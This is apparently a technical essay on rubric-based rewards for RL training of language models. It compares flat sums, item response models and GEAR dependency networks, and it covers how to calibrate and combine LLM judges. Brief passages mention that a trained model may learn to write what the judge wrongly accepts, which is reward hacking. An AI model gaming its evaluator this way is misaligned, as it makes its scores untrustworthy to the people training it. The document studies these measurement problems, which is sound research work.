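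As a reward, this approach would have an advantage over RRT because people decide what counts as good. It also doesn't require every criterion to rise with one quality. But it needs human ratings of the chosen questions, so it can't readily handle rubrics with new criteria for every prompt. Hashemi and colleagues did not train a language model on their score. They warn that texts written to score well could make the score less reliable, and they advise against using satisfaction alone as the goal because it can miss harms such as false information.

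Gunjal and colleagues have the judge give a single overall rating, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes as scoring the whole checklist at once. This leaves the judge to combine the criteria, with instructions to consider them all "holistically". The importance labels may have little effect. In one experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained with rubrics that lacked the labels scored 38.8% on medical prompts, compared with 37.2% for a model trained with the full rubrics. The judge's scale from 1 to 10 also creates ties. In a group of 16 responses, at least seven must share a rating with another response.

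The single rating did well in training, while the overall rating in Hashemi and colleagues' experiment was worse than guessing the average. These results don't necessarily conflict. The judges are different models, and the first sees the full list of prompt-specific criteria while the second answers one general question about satisfaction. A rating can also be useful for ranking responses even if its values are far from people's ratings.

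### Quality is not utility

The main objection to RRT is that its reward estimates quality rather than expected utility. The formula for $\hat{z}_i$ contains no utility weights. Suppose all four potassium criteria have the same difficulty and discrimination. A response that meets only C1 and C2 earns 7 points and one that meets only C3 and C4 earns 5, but RRT gives them the same reward.

When criteria differ in difficulty, the ranking depends on how common each failure is. Suppose one response fails only C1, the statement that the potassium reading is normal, and another fails only C2, the conclusion that low potassium is an unlikely cause. Let every discrimination be 1 and the difficulties of C2, C3 and C4 be 0.

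| Difficulty of C1 | Reward if only C1 fails | Reward if only C2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most responses fail it) | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| −1 (most responses pass it) | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The response without the basic fact ranks first if most responses leave that fact out, and second if most include it. The 4 points for C1, the 3 points for C2, and C2's dependence on C1 don't affect this ranking. For a safety criterion, this would mean that a dangerous mistake is penalized more when it is rare than when many responses make it. An author would probably want a large penalty in both cases.

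A defender of RRT can reply that quality and points usually rise together. Yazdani and colleagues prove that, in their model, expected points increase strictly with quality, so they can't fall if training shifts the whole distribution of quality upwards. This is reassuring about the general direction of training, but RRT can still prefer the wrong response in a particular group.

A single dimension also can't represent a tradeoff between criteria. Suppose a rubric rewards both a brief reply and a full account of the possible causes of leg cramps. Long replies tend to pass one criterion and fail the other, but RRT requires the probability of passing each to rise with the same quality. At best, it can give one criterion a discrimination near zero, which nearly removes that criterion from the reward however many points it carries. A weighted sum handles the tradeoff easily because the rubric's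 author uses points to set how much brevity counts.

A model might combine the two ideas by using the other verdicts to correct a doubtful one, then applying the author's points to the corrected probabilities. It would need to distinguish whether a criterion is actually met from whether it is judged to be met. RRT models only the verdict, so a judge's mistake has the same effect as a real failure.

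Yazdani and colleagues limit their claims to rubrics whose criteria are "monotone indicators of a shared target", meaning that better responses are more likely to pass each criterion. Within that scope, they report that their main model scores higher on average than it does under GRPO with points, and they use the same parameters to choose which criteria to judge. When they checked local independence, they found that similarly worded criteria remain dependent after accounting for quality, and they suggest modelling this dependence directly. For rubrics with explicit tradeoffs, they suggest several hidden qualities instead of one. Someone would then have to decide how much each quality is worth before GRPO could use them as a reward.

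## Is a judge's score a marginal or a conditional probability?

The flat sum gives the potassium response a reward of 0.708, while GEAR with strong edges gives it 0.394 from the same four scores. Both rules calculate an expected utility from additive points, so at most one of them can be right about this response. The rewards differ because the flat sum treats C2's score of 0.9 as the marginal probability that the response concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause, while GEAR treats it as the conditional probability of that conclusion given that the response states that the reading is normal (C1).

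Lv and colleagues define the score as a local estimate of the probability that the criterion holds, given the prompt, the response and the criterion's text. This is a marginal probability, since it isn't conditioned on the other criteria, but their network uses the score differently.

### One discount or two

The 100 similar responses from the earlier example show what happens when a rule receives the wrong kind of score. Half of them state that the reading is normal. The conclusion appears in 90% of that half and 10% of the other half, or 50% overall. Suppose the judge correctly gives C1 a score of 0.5, and the retention factor is the true ratio, 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11. C1 is worth 4 points and C2 is worth 3, so the correct expected utility is 3.5 points.

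| Judge's score for C2 | Flat sum | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (marginal) | 3.50 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 (conditional on C1) | 4.70 | 3.50 |

The marginal score of 0.5 is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, so it already accounts for responses that lack the basic fact. When the network multiplies it by 0.56, it discounts for the missing fact a second time. If the score is conditional, the flat sum never applies this discount, so it counts C2 as if every response had stated the fact.

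Someone with marginal scores could still use the network correctly by converting them first. If $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the marginal probabilities of a child and its only parent, the child's conditional probability when the parent holds is

$$p_i = \frac{q_i}{\lambda_{ij} + (1 - \lambda_{ij})\,q_j}$$

The topological update then multiplies $p_i$ by the same bracket, which recovers $q_i$. So if the marginals are correct, a correctly used network gives the same reward as the flat sum.

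This conversion fails in the potassium example. A strong edge implies that C2 holds at most 20% of the time when C1 fails. With C1 at 0.4, C2's marginal probability therefore can't exceed 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. Dividing C2's 0.9 by 0.52 gives 1.73, which isn't a probability. Marginal probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 contradict the edge, so either a score is wrong or the edge isn't a claim about how often the conclusion appears without the fact.

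False credit can occur even with a perfect judge, which suggests that the problem lies in how points are assigned. If C1 = 0 and C2 = 1 are facts about the text, no probability needs correcting, and the only open question is how many points the conclusion deserves.

### The same reward from independent events

As the credit for C2 showed, a non-additive utility can produce the same number as GEAR. In a graph one level deep, in which no parent has a parent of its own, this is true of the whole reward. Under GEAR, points are additive and each child's event depends on its parents' events. The parents are independent of each other, so the topological update is exact, and the expected utility is

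$$\sum_{i \in \text{roots}} w_i\,p_i \;+ \sum_{i \in \text{children}} w_i\,p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\lambda_{ij} + (1 - \lambda_{ij})\,p_j\big)$$

where the roots are the criteria without parents.

Now suppose instead that all the events are independent, that every score is a marginal probability, and that the author's utility is

$$U = \sum_{i \in \text{roots}} w_i\,C_i \;+ \sum_{i \in \text{children}} w_i\,C_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \lambda_{ij}^{\,1 - C_j}$$

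A response that meets a child criterion earns its full points if all the parents hold, and each failed parent multiplies those points by its retention factor. Independence lets us take the expectation of each factor separately:

$$\mathbb{E}[C_i] = p_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{ij}^{\,1 - C_j}\big] = p_j \cdot 1 + (1 - p_j)\,\lambda_{ij} = \lambda_{ij} + (1 - \lambda_{ij})\,p_j$$

Multiplying these factors and adding up the terms gives the first formula again. The two accounts agree for every set of scores, weights and retention factors, so we can't tell which one is true from the scores, the rewards or the trained model.

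The two accounts give the retention factor different meanings. In GEAR's network, 0.2 is a claim about how often responses that omit the fact still draw the conclusion, which we could check by reading such responses and counting. In the independent account, 0.2 is the author's choice of how much credit to give a conclusion stated without the fact that supports it.

I think the account in terms of points fits rubrics better. Once a judge has read the response, the fact that C1 holds gives little further evidence about C2, unless the same passage determines both. Anyone who accepts this account needs only marginal scores from the judge and some reason to believe that its uncertainties about different criteria are roughly independent.

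Deeper graphs also have an equivalent utility if the network's probabilities are exact, but few authors would choose it. GEAR's suppression fades along a chain, so the equivalent utility gives a larger share of the points to conclusions further from the missing fact, which is hard to defend as a way of assigning points.

### What rewriting the criteria tests

Lv and colleagues ran the experiment relevant to these readings when they wrote the parents' conditions into the child criteria. They kept the judge, weights, dependency labels and random seeds the same. The table shows the average scores that a larger judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the trained models on the three benchmarks.

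| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original criteria, flat sum | 66.4 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| Rewritten criteria, flat sum | 69.9 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Original criteria, GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 | 73.3 |

Rewriting recovers a little over half of GEAR's advantage. The standard deviation across three training runs is only 0.4 to 0.6 points for the flat sum and GEAR, so the gaps are probably not due to random seeds.

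If the original scores were correct marginals and points were additive, the flat sum would already be the right reward, and we would expect no gain from either change. Both changes helped, which is evidence against holding both assumptions together. However, the final score is the mean normalized rubric score, which doesn't appear to use the dependency graph. If it doesn't, training on the flat sum optimized the final measure directly and still scored lower. GEAR may provide a better learning signal under GRPO, which wouldn't make its reward a more accurate expected utility.

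The conditional reading and the independent account with non-additive points both predict that rewriting helps. When a child criterion is rewritten, the judge estimates the joint probability that the parent and child conditions hold. GEAR calculates roughly the same quantity from two separate scores. With a perfect judge and retention factors of zero, the two methods would give nearly the same reward, so the result isn't evidence for one account over the other.

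The remaining 3.1-point gap could have several causes. A rewritten criterion, if read strictly, earns nothing when its parent fails, while GEAR keeps 60% of the child's probability when the edge is weak. If the rewritten text includes only the direct parents' conditions, it also misses a failure two steps back. Lv and colleagues prefer a third explanation, separate judging, which would matter if a small judge handles compound conditions badly.

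A more direct test would have the judge score the same responses with the original and the rewritten criteria, then divide the rewritten child's score by the parent's score. In the 100 responses, this gives 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. An original score for the child near 0.9 would support the conditional reading, and one near 0.5 would support the marginal reading. The test works only for pairs of criteria where the marginal and conditional probabilities differ.

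### Prompts for each quantity

On HealthBench, Lv and colleagues prompt the judge for "the probability that the criterion is satisfied" and don't mention parents. The plain meaning of this wording is a marginal probability. One request can contain up to four criteria, so a parent and child may appear together, but the prompt has no instruction to assume that the parent holds.

Different questions would elicit the different probabilities. The last column gives the correct answers for the 100 similar responses.

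| Quantity | Question to the judge | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | How likely is it that the response concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause? | 0.50 |
| Conditional on C1 | Suppose the response states that the reading is normal. How likely is it to reach this conclusion? | 0.90 |
| Conditional on C1 failing | Suppose the response does not state that the reading is normal. How likely is it to reach this conclusion? | 0.10 |
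| Joint | How likely is it that the response states that the reading is normal and reaches this conclusion? | 0.45 |

These answers constrain each other. With C1 at 0.5, the marginal must equal 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the joint must equal 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If a judge's answers are far from satisfying these equations, at least one answer isn't the probability requested. The ratio of the two conditional answers would also give an estimate of the retention factor for each response, which could replace the fixed value of 0.2.

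The conditional questions are strange when the judge can read the text. If a response clearly omits the fact, the judge has to answer about a hypothetical response that includes it, and the answer depends on which hypothetical response it uses. The question makes more sense for an ambiguous sentence such as "Your potassium came back at 3.9, so I would look elsewhere." Here the question is whether a judge that counts the sentence as stating that the reading is normal should also count it as concluding that low potassium is an unlikely cause.

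A prompt could skip probabilities and ask the judge how many of the 3 points the conclusion has earned, given everything else in the response. This probably comes closest to what the author wants, but it lets the judge make part of the author's decision about utility.

For WritingBench and PLawBench, neither reading fits well, because the scores are rescaled grades or partial points. A grade of 7 out of 10 for structure measures how good the structure is. An author may value that at 70% of the points, which suits a flat sum. But if structure is the parent of another criterion, GEAR treats the 0.7 as a 30% chance that the parent's condition fails, which is different from a measure of quality. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their scores need not be calibrated probabilities.

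### How accurate the scores are

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the criteria hold, so that about 80% of criteria scored 0.8 do hold. Most published tests instead measure whether yes-or-no verdicts are correct. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 such decisions about whether a response follows one instruction. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on criteria that hold and the accuracy on criteria that don't, so guessing scores 50%.

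Qwen3-8B, which supplies GEAR's training scores, was 81.7% accurate on the easier part of the test. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.4% on the easier part to 56.0% on the harder part. These figures probably understate accuracy on an ordinary rubric, because Pan and colleagues first removed every criterion on which four judges agreed. The reference labels came from other models, and people agreed with only 85.0% of a sample of 160.

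The way of asking makes a large difference.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole checklist, with reasoning | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One criterion per call, verdict only | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One criterion per call, with reasoning | 77.4 | 82.2 |

GEAR's judge scores up to four criteria per call and gives no reasoning, so its scores could probably improve without any change to the aggregation rule. Pan and colleagues found that criteria with conditional logic were about as easy to judge as the average criterion for all four judges they compared, which casts some doubt on the idea that rewritten criteria are harder to judge. However, those judges are stronger than Qwen3-8B and may handle conditions better.

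Judges' agreement with people varies by task. A judge in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) matched human annotators on 89.3% of 664 rubric items from training, with a kappa of 0.76. In medicine, the human labels are less certain. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), Hisada, Orimo and colleagues adapted HealthBench for Japan and had two physicians mark the same responses. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criterion judgements, with a kappa of 0.51. For a criterion that divides physicians, a score of 0.5 may be the best available answer.

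Good calibration against the judge's own verdicts isn't enough. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) uses item response theory to turn comparisons between documents into predicted pass probabilities. This lowers the average gap between predicted and observed pass rates from 0.371 to 0.017, but the observed rates come from the judge. If the judge is too generous, these predictions can reproduce its generosity almost perfectly. (The calibrated scores also agreed better with human grades when the researchers compared different queries.)

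Some of the error is a constant shift on each criterion. When *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) allowed for one such shift per criterion, the judges were at most 5 points below a human reference on 27 of 31 criteria, though they were still 12.7 points below it on the factuality of long answers. But estimating the shift requires human marks on each criterion, which a rubric written for a single prompt rarely has.

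### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the judge passes something that should pass, and $q_0$ the probability that it fails something that should fail. If the judge passes a share $\hat{p}$ of the responses, the estimate of the true share is

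$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In one of their examples, the judge wrongly fails 10% of correct responses and wrongly passes 30% of incorrect ones, so $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. If the judge has these error rates on C1, and 50 of the 100 similar responses truly state that the reading is normal, it passes 45 of those 50 and 15 of the other 50, so $\hat{p} = 0.60$. The correction recovers the true share of 0.5, since (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 0.5.

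This is an estimate for the group, but a reward must be computed for each response. Applied to a single verdict, the formula gives 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 for a pass and −0.3/0.6 = −0.5 for a failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such values as rewards. They are correct on average, since a response that truly passes gets an average of 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 and one that truly fails gets an average of 0. But the individual values are outside the range from 0 to 1, so they can't be probabilities that a parent holds.

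That probability comes from Bayes' rule and depends on how common the condition is. When half of the responses meet C1, C1 has a 75% chance of holding after a pass and a 12.5% chance after a failure. If training raises the share to 90%, the chance after a failure from the same judge rises to 56%. Under a strong edge, a child with a failed parent verdict would then keep 65% of its credit instead of 30%. Calibration that was correct at the start of training can therefore become wrong even if the judge's error rates never change.

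Correcting the verdicts may have no effect under GRPO when the reward is their flat sum. Cai and colleagues point out that the advantage calculation cancels the correction for a single yes-or-no reward. It also cancels the correction for a flat sum if every criterion has the same error rates, because the correction then only shifts and rescales the total.

If the rates differ between criteria, the correction changes the criteria's relative weights. Each verdict's weight becomes $w_i/J_i$, where $J_i$ is that criterion's denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. With $J = 0.6$ for C1 and 0.9 for C2, their weights of 4 and 3 become 6.7 and 3.3. This makes the expected reward correct, but it gives extra influence to the criterion that the judge marks less reliably. Rubric Response Theory tends to give less influence to criteria that are marked less reliably.

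Error rates that don't change the ranking of responses under a flat sum can change it in a network. Suppose C1 and C2 are worth 4 and 3 points and have a strong edge between them. Each score is the average of many verdicts from the judge with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a true-negative rate of 0.7, so a true probability $p$ becomes a score of $0.3 + 0.6p$.

| Response | True probabilities of C1 and C2 | Network points, true probabilities | Network points, judge's scores |
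|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 1.0 | 1.24 | 2.76 |
| B | 0.3 and 0.2 | 1.46 | 2.66 |

The network should rank B above A, but the judge's scores make it rank A above B. The flat sum ranks A above B with either set of numbers. Correcting the scores therefore matters more for the network than for the flat sum, even when the judge treats every criterion alike.

The correction needs human labels to estimate the judge's error rates. In the same example, Lee and colleagues find that a 95% confidence interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 labelled responses when the judge passes 30% of responses. A rubric written for only one prompt can't supply that many, so researchers would have to pool similar criteria and assume that the judge has the same error rates on each.

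*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that weak judges make this harder. The correction divides by $J$, so a small $J$ magnifies every error in the estimated rates. Since balanced accuracy is the average of $q_0$ and $q_1$, the *RubricEval* results imply a $J$ of about 0.63 for Qwen3-8B on the easier criteria, but only 0.12 for GPT-4o on the harder ones. Dividing by 0.12 makes an error about eight times larger.

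The judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the responses. On biology questions, Fiedler estimated a $J$ of 0.09 for one judge on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. In one of his comparisons, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Lee and colleagues prove that their method tolerates a change in the true pass rate, but they assume that the judge's error rates stay the same. That assumption may fail in reinforcement learning, because the model keeps changing and may learn to write what the judge wrongly accepts.

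### Errors in a parent's score

GEAR is more sensitive to C1 and less sensitive to the other three criteria. The table shows how much the potassium response's reward changes under strong edges if one score is 0.1 too high.

| Criterion with the error | Flat sum | GEAR |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.033 | 0.077 |
| C2 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| C3 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| C4 | 0.025 | 0.008 |

An error in C1 moves GEAR's reward more than twice as far as it moves the flat sum. An error in C4 matters only a third as much, because GEAR already discounts that criterion heavily. An author with a small budget for human labels should therefore spend most of it on the parent criteria. Extra judge calls can't replace those labels if the judge consistently misreads a criterion.

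There is some evidence that doubtful parents cost responses credit they have earned. Lv and colleagues had people label 300 dependency cases. Where the labels showed that the dependency was satisfied, GEAR kept only 64.8% of the child's utility. That is much better than the 23.1% for hard gating, but if every child had one parent and a strong edge, it would correspond to an average parent probability of just 0.56. (Some children have several parents or other types of edge, so the real average may be higher.)

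Such errors can determine which response training favours. If the judge had scored the ambiguous sentence in the original potassium response 0.65 on C1 instead of 0.4, that response's GEAR reward would have risen to 0.590 and tied with the second response's.

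## Where the dependence comes from: the rubric, the response or the judge

In GEAR, an error on C1 spreads to other criteria because the network links them, but verdicts on two criteria can also agree for reasons that the network's edges don't represent. The rubric may make one criterion presuppose the other, good responses may tend to meet both, or the judge may make the same mistake about both. These cases need different rewards even though they can produce identical verdicts.

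Suppose a judge gives verdicts on C1 (the reading is normal) and C2 (low potassium is an unlikely cause) for 100 responses. It passes 45 on both criteria, five on C1 only and five on C2 only, and fails 45 on both. The correlation between the verdicts is 0.8. Any of the following would give these counts:

- C2 presupposes C1. The verdicts are correct, and most responses that state the fact go on to draw the conclusion that follows from it.
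- Half of the responses are careful and half are careless. A careful one passes each criterion with probability 0.947 and a careless one with probability 0.053, independently. The share that passes both is then (0.947² + 0.053²)/2 = 0.45.
- The judge goes by tone. Each condition really holds in half of the responses, independently of the other. The judge passes 40 confident responses on both criteria and fails 40 hesitant ones on both, whatever they contain. It reads only the other 20 properly, and five of those show each pattern.

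With 4 points for C1 and 3 for C2, the same verdicts mean different things in each case.

| Verdicts on C1, C2 | Responses | Points if C2 counts only with C1 | Chance that the response is careful | Expected points if the judge goes by tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass, pass | 45 | 7 | 0.997 | 3.9 |
| pass, fail | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| fail, pass | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| fail, fail | 45 | 0 | 0.003 | 3.1 |

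If the judge goes by tone, a response that passes only C1 is worth slightly more than one that passes both criteria, because split verdicts occur only when the judge has read the response, while 40 of the 45 double passes are guesses. A flat sum would give 4 points to the first response and 7 to the second. We can't tell from the counts whether the judge goes by tone, so we need other evidence to identify the cause of the dependence.

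### Criteria that presuppose one another

GEAR takes the rubric as the source of dependence. Its labelling model is given no responses, so GEAR's edges can't come from how often two criteria occur together or from how a judge tends to score.

Lv and colleagues tested whether the particular edges matter by training on HealthBench with altered graphs. The flat sum scored 56.7, and a randomly rewired graph with the same number and types of edges scored 55.8. The original edges with one shared retention factor scored 60.4, and the full method scored 62.9. Discounting therefore helps when it is applied to the labelled children, but not when it is applied to criteria at random.

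This is good evidence that the edges contain useful information, though perhaps not only about meaning. A fact and the conclusion drawn from it probably also appear together in good responses, and a judge may read both from the same sentence.

### Responses that are good throughout

Yazdani and colleagues checked how much of the agreement between criteria a single hidden quality can explain. For each prompt, they fitted their item response model to the verdicts on 48 responses and compared each pair of criteria with the model's prediction. Their measure is mutual information, the number of bits that one verdict reveals about another. It is zero for independent verdicts and 0.53 bits for the counts in the example.

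A model fitted to 48 responses leaves some apparent dependence even when its assumptions are true. To estimate how much, ten sets of verdicts per prompt were simulated from the fitted model and analysed in the same way. The dependence found in the simulated verdicts was then subtracted from the dependence found in the real ones.

They also looked for pairs of criteria whose verdicts agree more than quality predicts. For each pair, they estimated quality from the other criteria only, then correlated the parts of the two verdicts that this estimate didn't explain. The last two columns show how often this correlation was unusually high among criteria with similar wording.

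| Prompts | Average correlation between verdicts | Mutual information explained by quality | Similarly worded pairs with excess agreement | Expected under local independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.04 | 72.8% | 23.5% | 11.6% |
| Science | 0.09 | 76.4% | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Science, from Gunjal and colleagues | 0.12 | 75.4% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| RubricBench, with human-written rubrics | 0.11 | 85.3% | 16.4% | 10.7% |

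A single quality explains most of the dependence between criteria, and the rest is concentrated among criteria with similar wording. For the pairs with the least similar wording, agreement was within 0.7 percentage points of the expected rate.

The average correlations are much weaker than the 0.8 in the example, so quality explains most of an effect that is usually small. Averaged over the four datasets, 5.9% of pairs agreed unusually often for the model and 8.1% unusually rarely. If local independence held, 5% would be flagged in total. Pairs that rarely pass together may be tradeoffs, such as brevity against completeness.

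The excess among similar criteria may arise because two criteria require the same thing, because one presupposes the other, or because the judge misreads a sentence that decides both. C1 and C2 both mention potassium, so a GEAR edge and an accidental duplicate could look alike in this test.

The fitted quality may also reflect the judge's biases. One judge supplied every verdict, so a bias toward long or confident responses would raise many verdicts together, and the fitted quality would rise with them.

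### A judge that agrees with itself

Repeating a judgement shows how much of a judge's error is random. When Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge each case three times, all three verdicts agreed in 96.19% of cases, and only 1.27% of verdicts differed from the majority.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. Other judges have matched human verdicts only about 78% to 89% of the time in the comparisons discussed earlier. If GPT-5.5 is similar, most of its mistakes recur on every call, so averaging repeated calls would remove few of them.

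Even rare disagreements between verdicts can change a ranking, because responses to one prompt often differ on only a few criteria. In a smaller sample, two verdicts on the same criterion agreed 94.9% of the time. But when rubric points ranked one response above another, repeated judging preserved that order only 70.6% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the item response reward.

A judge could also produce dependence by scoring several criteria in one call. Yazdani and colleagues send one criterion per call, so a shared call can't have caused the correlations in their data. Lv and colleagues send up to four, purely for efficiency. Their legal rubrics average four criteria, so a single call can contain an entire rubric.

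A judge that sees C1 and C2 together may be more prone to the halo effect. It might also lower its C2 score because C1 failed, and GEAR would then apply the same discount again. Pan and colleagues found that judges are more accurate with one criterion per call, but we can't infer from accuracy whether the errors are correlated. A direct test would be to score the same responses both ways and compare the correlations for pairs of criteria scored in the same call with those for pairs scored in separate calls.

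If joint scoring does correlate the errors, a flat sum becomes noisier. In the potassium rubric, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 give the reward a standard deviation of 0.10. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the reward's standard deviation rises to 0.16.

### Several judges and one label

A second judge can expose mistakes that the first one repeats, if it doesn't share them. The classic way to combine judges is a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Each item has one hidden label $Y \in \{0, 1\}$, and each judge $j$ casts a vote $J_j$ on it. For C1, the label is whether the response actually states that the reading is normal.

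Judge $j$ votes 1 with probability $\alpha_j$ when the label is 1, and votes 0 with probability $\beta_j$ when the label is 0. The model assumes that the votes are independent once the label is known. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log \frac{P(Y=1 \mid J)}{P(Y=0 \mid J)} = b + \sum_j w_j J_j, \qquad w_j = \log \frac{\alpha_j \beta_j}{(1-\alpha_j)(1-\beta_j)}$$

where $b$ doesn't depend on the votes. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both labels gets a weight of 4.4, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.8.

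The method needs no known labels. It starts with a guess at each label, estimates every judge's error rates from those guesses, uses the rates to revise the label probabilities, and repeats until the estimates converge. This is expectation maximization, which the item response reward also uses.

When judges share mistakes, assuming they are independent overstates the evidence their agreement provides. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, and half of the items have label 1. If the judges are independent, three votes for 1 give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. If they are copies of one another, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. Language models often share training data and designs, so the correct odds are probably somewhere between these two.

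Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, replace the assumption with an Ising model, which gives every pair of judges its own interaction:

$$P(J \mid Y=y) = \frac{1}{Z_y} \exp\Big(\sum_j J_j\, h_{j,y} + \sum_{j<k} J_j J_k\, W_{jk,y}\Big)$$

The number $h_{j,y}$, called a field, sets how readily judge $j$ votes 1 on items with label $y$. A positive coupling $W_{jk,y}$ makes judges $j$ and $k$ more likely to vote 1 together, and a negative one makes this less likely. The constant $Z_y$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. When all couplings are zero, the model reduces to the Dawid–Skene model.

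The best rule follows from dividing the probability for label 1 by the probability for label 0:

$$\log \frac{P(Y=1 \mid J)}{P(Y=0 \mid J)} = b_0 + \sum_j J_j \big(h_{j,1} - h_{j,0}\big) + \sum_{j<k} J_j J_k \big(W_{jk,1} - W_{jk,0}\big)$$

If the couplings are the same for both labels, the last sum vanishes and the best rule is still a weighted vote. Its weights differ from Dawid and Skene's because they account for the dependence. Pairs of votes need their own terms only if the pattern of agreement changes with the label.

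### Three annotators and an unlikely pattern

Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example in which annotators 1 and 3 tend to agree and annotator 2 differs from both. The two labels are equally common and have the same couplings. The weights in the table follow from their published numbers.

| Annotator | Votes 1 when the label is 0 | Votes 1 when the label is 1 | Weight assuming independence | Correct weight |
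|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 28.0% | −3.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.1 | −2.1 |
| 3 | 98.0% | 25.5% | −4.9 | −6.3 |

Suppose the annotators vote 0, 1 and 1. The rule that assumes independence gives label 1 a probability of 0.968, even though it uses each annotator's exact error rates. The correct probability is 0.038.

Annotator 2 causes most of the trouble. On its own, a vote of 1 from this annotator is evidence for label 1. But annotator 2 votes 1 mainly when the other two annotators don't, and once their votes are known, a 1 from annotator 2 is evidence against label 1.

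The example proves that ignoring dependence can reverse a conclusion, but it is an extreme case. The pattern 0, 1, 1 occurs in only about one item in 400. Over all eight patterns, the correct rule mislabels 13.8% of items and the independence rule 16.2%. Two of the annotators also usually vote for the wrong label, and few people would accept a judge that did so.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the independence rule can keep getting a fixed share of items wrong however many judges vote, even if every judge is better than chance. In their construction, the judges vote almost as a block on items with label 1, usually for 1 but sometimes for 0. When the block votes for 0, the independence rule treats each vote as separate evidence, so the probability it assigns to the wrong answer approaches 1 as judges are added. If half of the items have label 1 and the block votes for 0 on a fifth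 of those, the error rate stays near 10%.

The best rule's error falls to zero because it takes such near-unanimity as a sign of label 1, whichever way the votes go. This depends on agreement being much stronger for one label than for the other.

### Results with six judges

They also compared the rules on real tasks with six language models as judges. The tasks were deciding whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is correct.

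| Accuracy | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted majority | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Ising model, same couplings for both labels | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ising model, separate couplings | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The Ising model with separate couplings beats the weighted vote by 7 or 8 points. On relevance and toxicity, the version with shared couplings achieves most of that gain, and its best rule is also a weighted vote. Better weights therefore helped more on those tasks than adding terms for pairs of votes.

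This method combines several judges' votes on one label, rather than one judge's verdicts on several criteria. In a rubric reward, it could supply a better $p_i$ for C1 and C2 separately, but those scores would still need a flat sum, a network or some other rule to combine them. It can't represent how much credit C2 deserves when C1 fails.

Replacing judges with criteria would also require far more data than one prompt supplies. The model with separate couplings has 42 fields and couplings for six judges, which the researchers estimated using between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items. With eleven criteria it would have 132, but GEAR trains on eight responses per prompt.

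### Hidden distractors

Judges may agree because they all respond to something other than quality, such as length. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that a weak hidden influence like this looks almost the same as a set of couplings between judges. If length affects two judges with strengths 0.5 and 0.4, their coupling is about 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A positive coupling therefore doesn't prove that two judges are directly related.

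*From Many Voices to One* instead models the hidden influences, in a framework called CARE. CARE uses a Markov random field, a network of undirected links in which any two unlinked variables are independent once all the others are known. The judges' scores are observed, while the true quality and one or more distractors are hidden.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, develop the method in detail. For continuous scores, they start from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and split it into two parts:

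$$\Sigma^{-1} = S - L$$

The few non-zero entries off the diagonal of the matrix $S$ represent direct links between judges. The matrix $L$ has low rank, so a few hidden factors account for it. By default, the method treats the strongest factor in $L$ as quality and the rest as distractors. Human ratings of a few responses can identify the quality factor instead.

CARE was tested on 12 datasets with between 11 and 20 judges. Its largest reduction in error was 26.8%, measured against a majority vote. On the same dataset, averaging the judges' scores already removed much of that error, and CARE improved on the average by 9%. It had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. On the six with yes-or-no labels or preferences, one of its two versions was the most accurate on five.

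On a dataset of preferences from Reddit, the version based on $L$ reached 54.3% accuracy and the version for discrete qualities reached 69.5%, compared with 63.4% for a plain average. Someone without labelled data would have to choose between the two versions based on the form of the scores.

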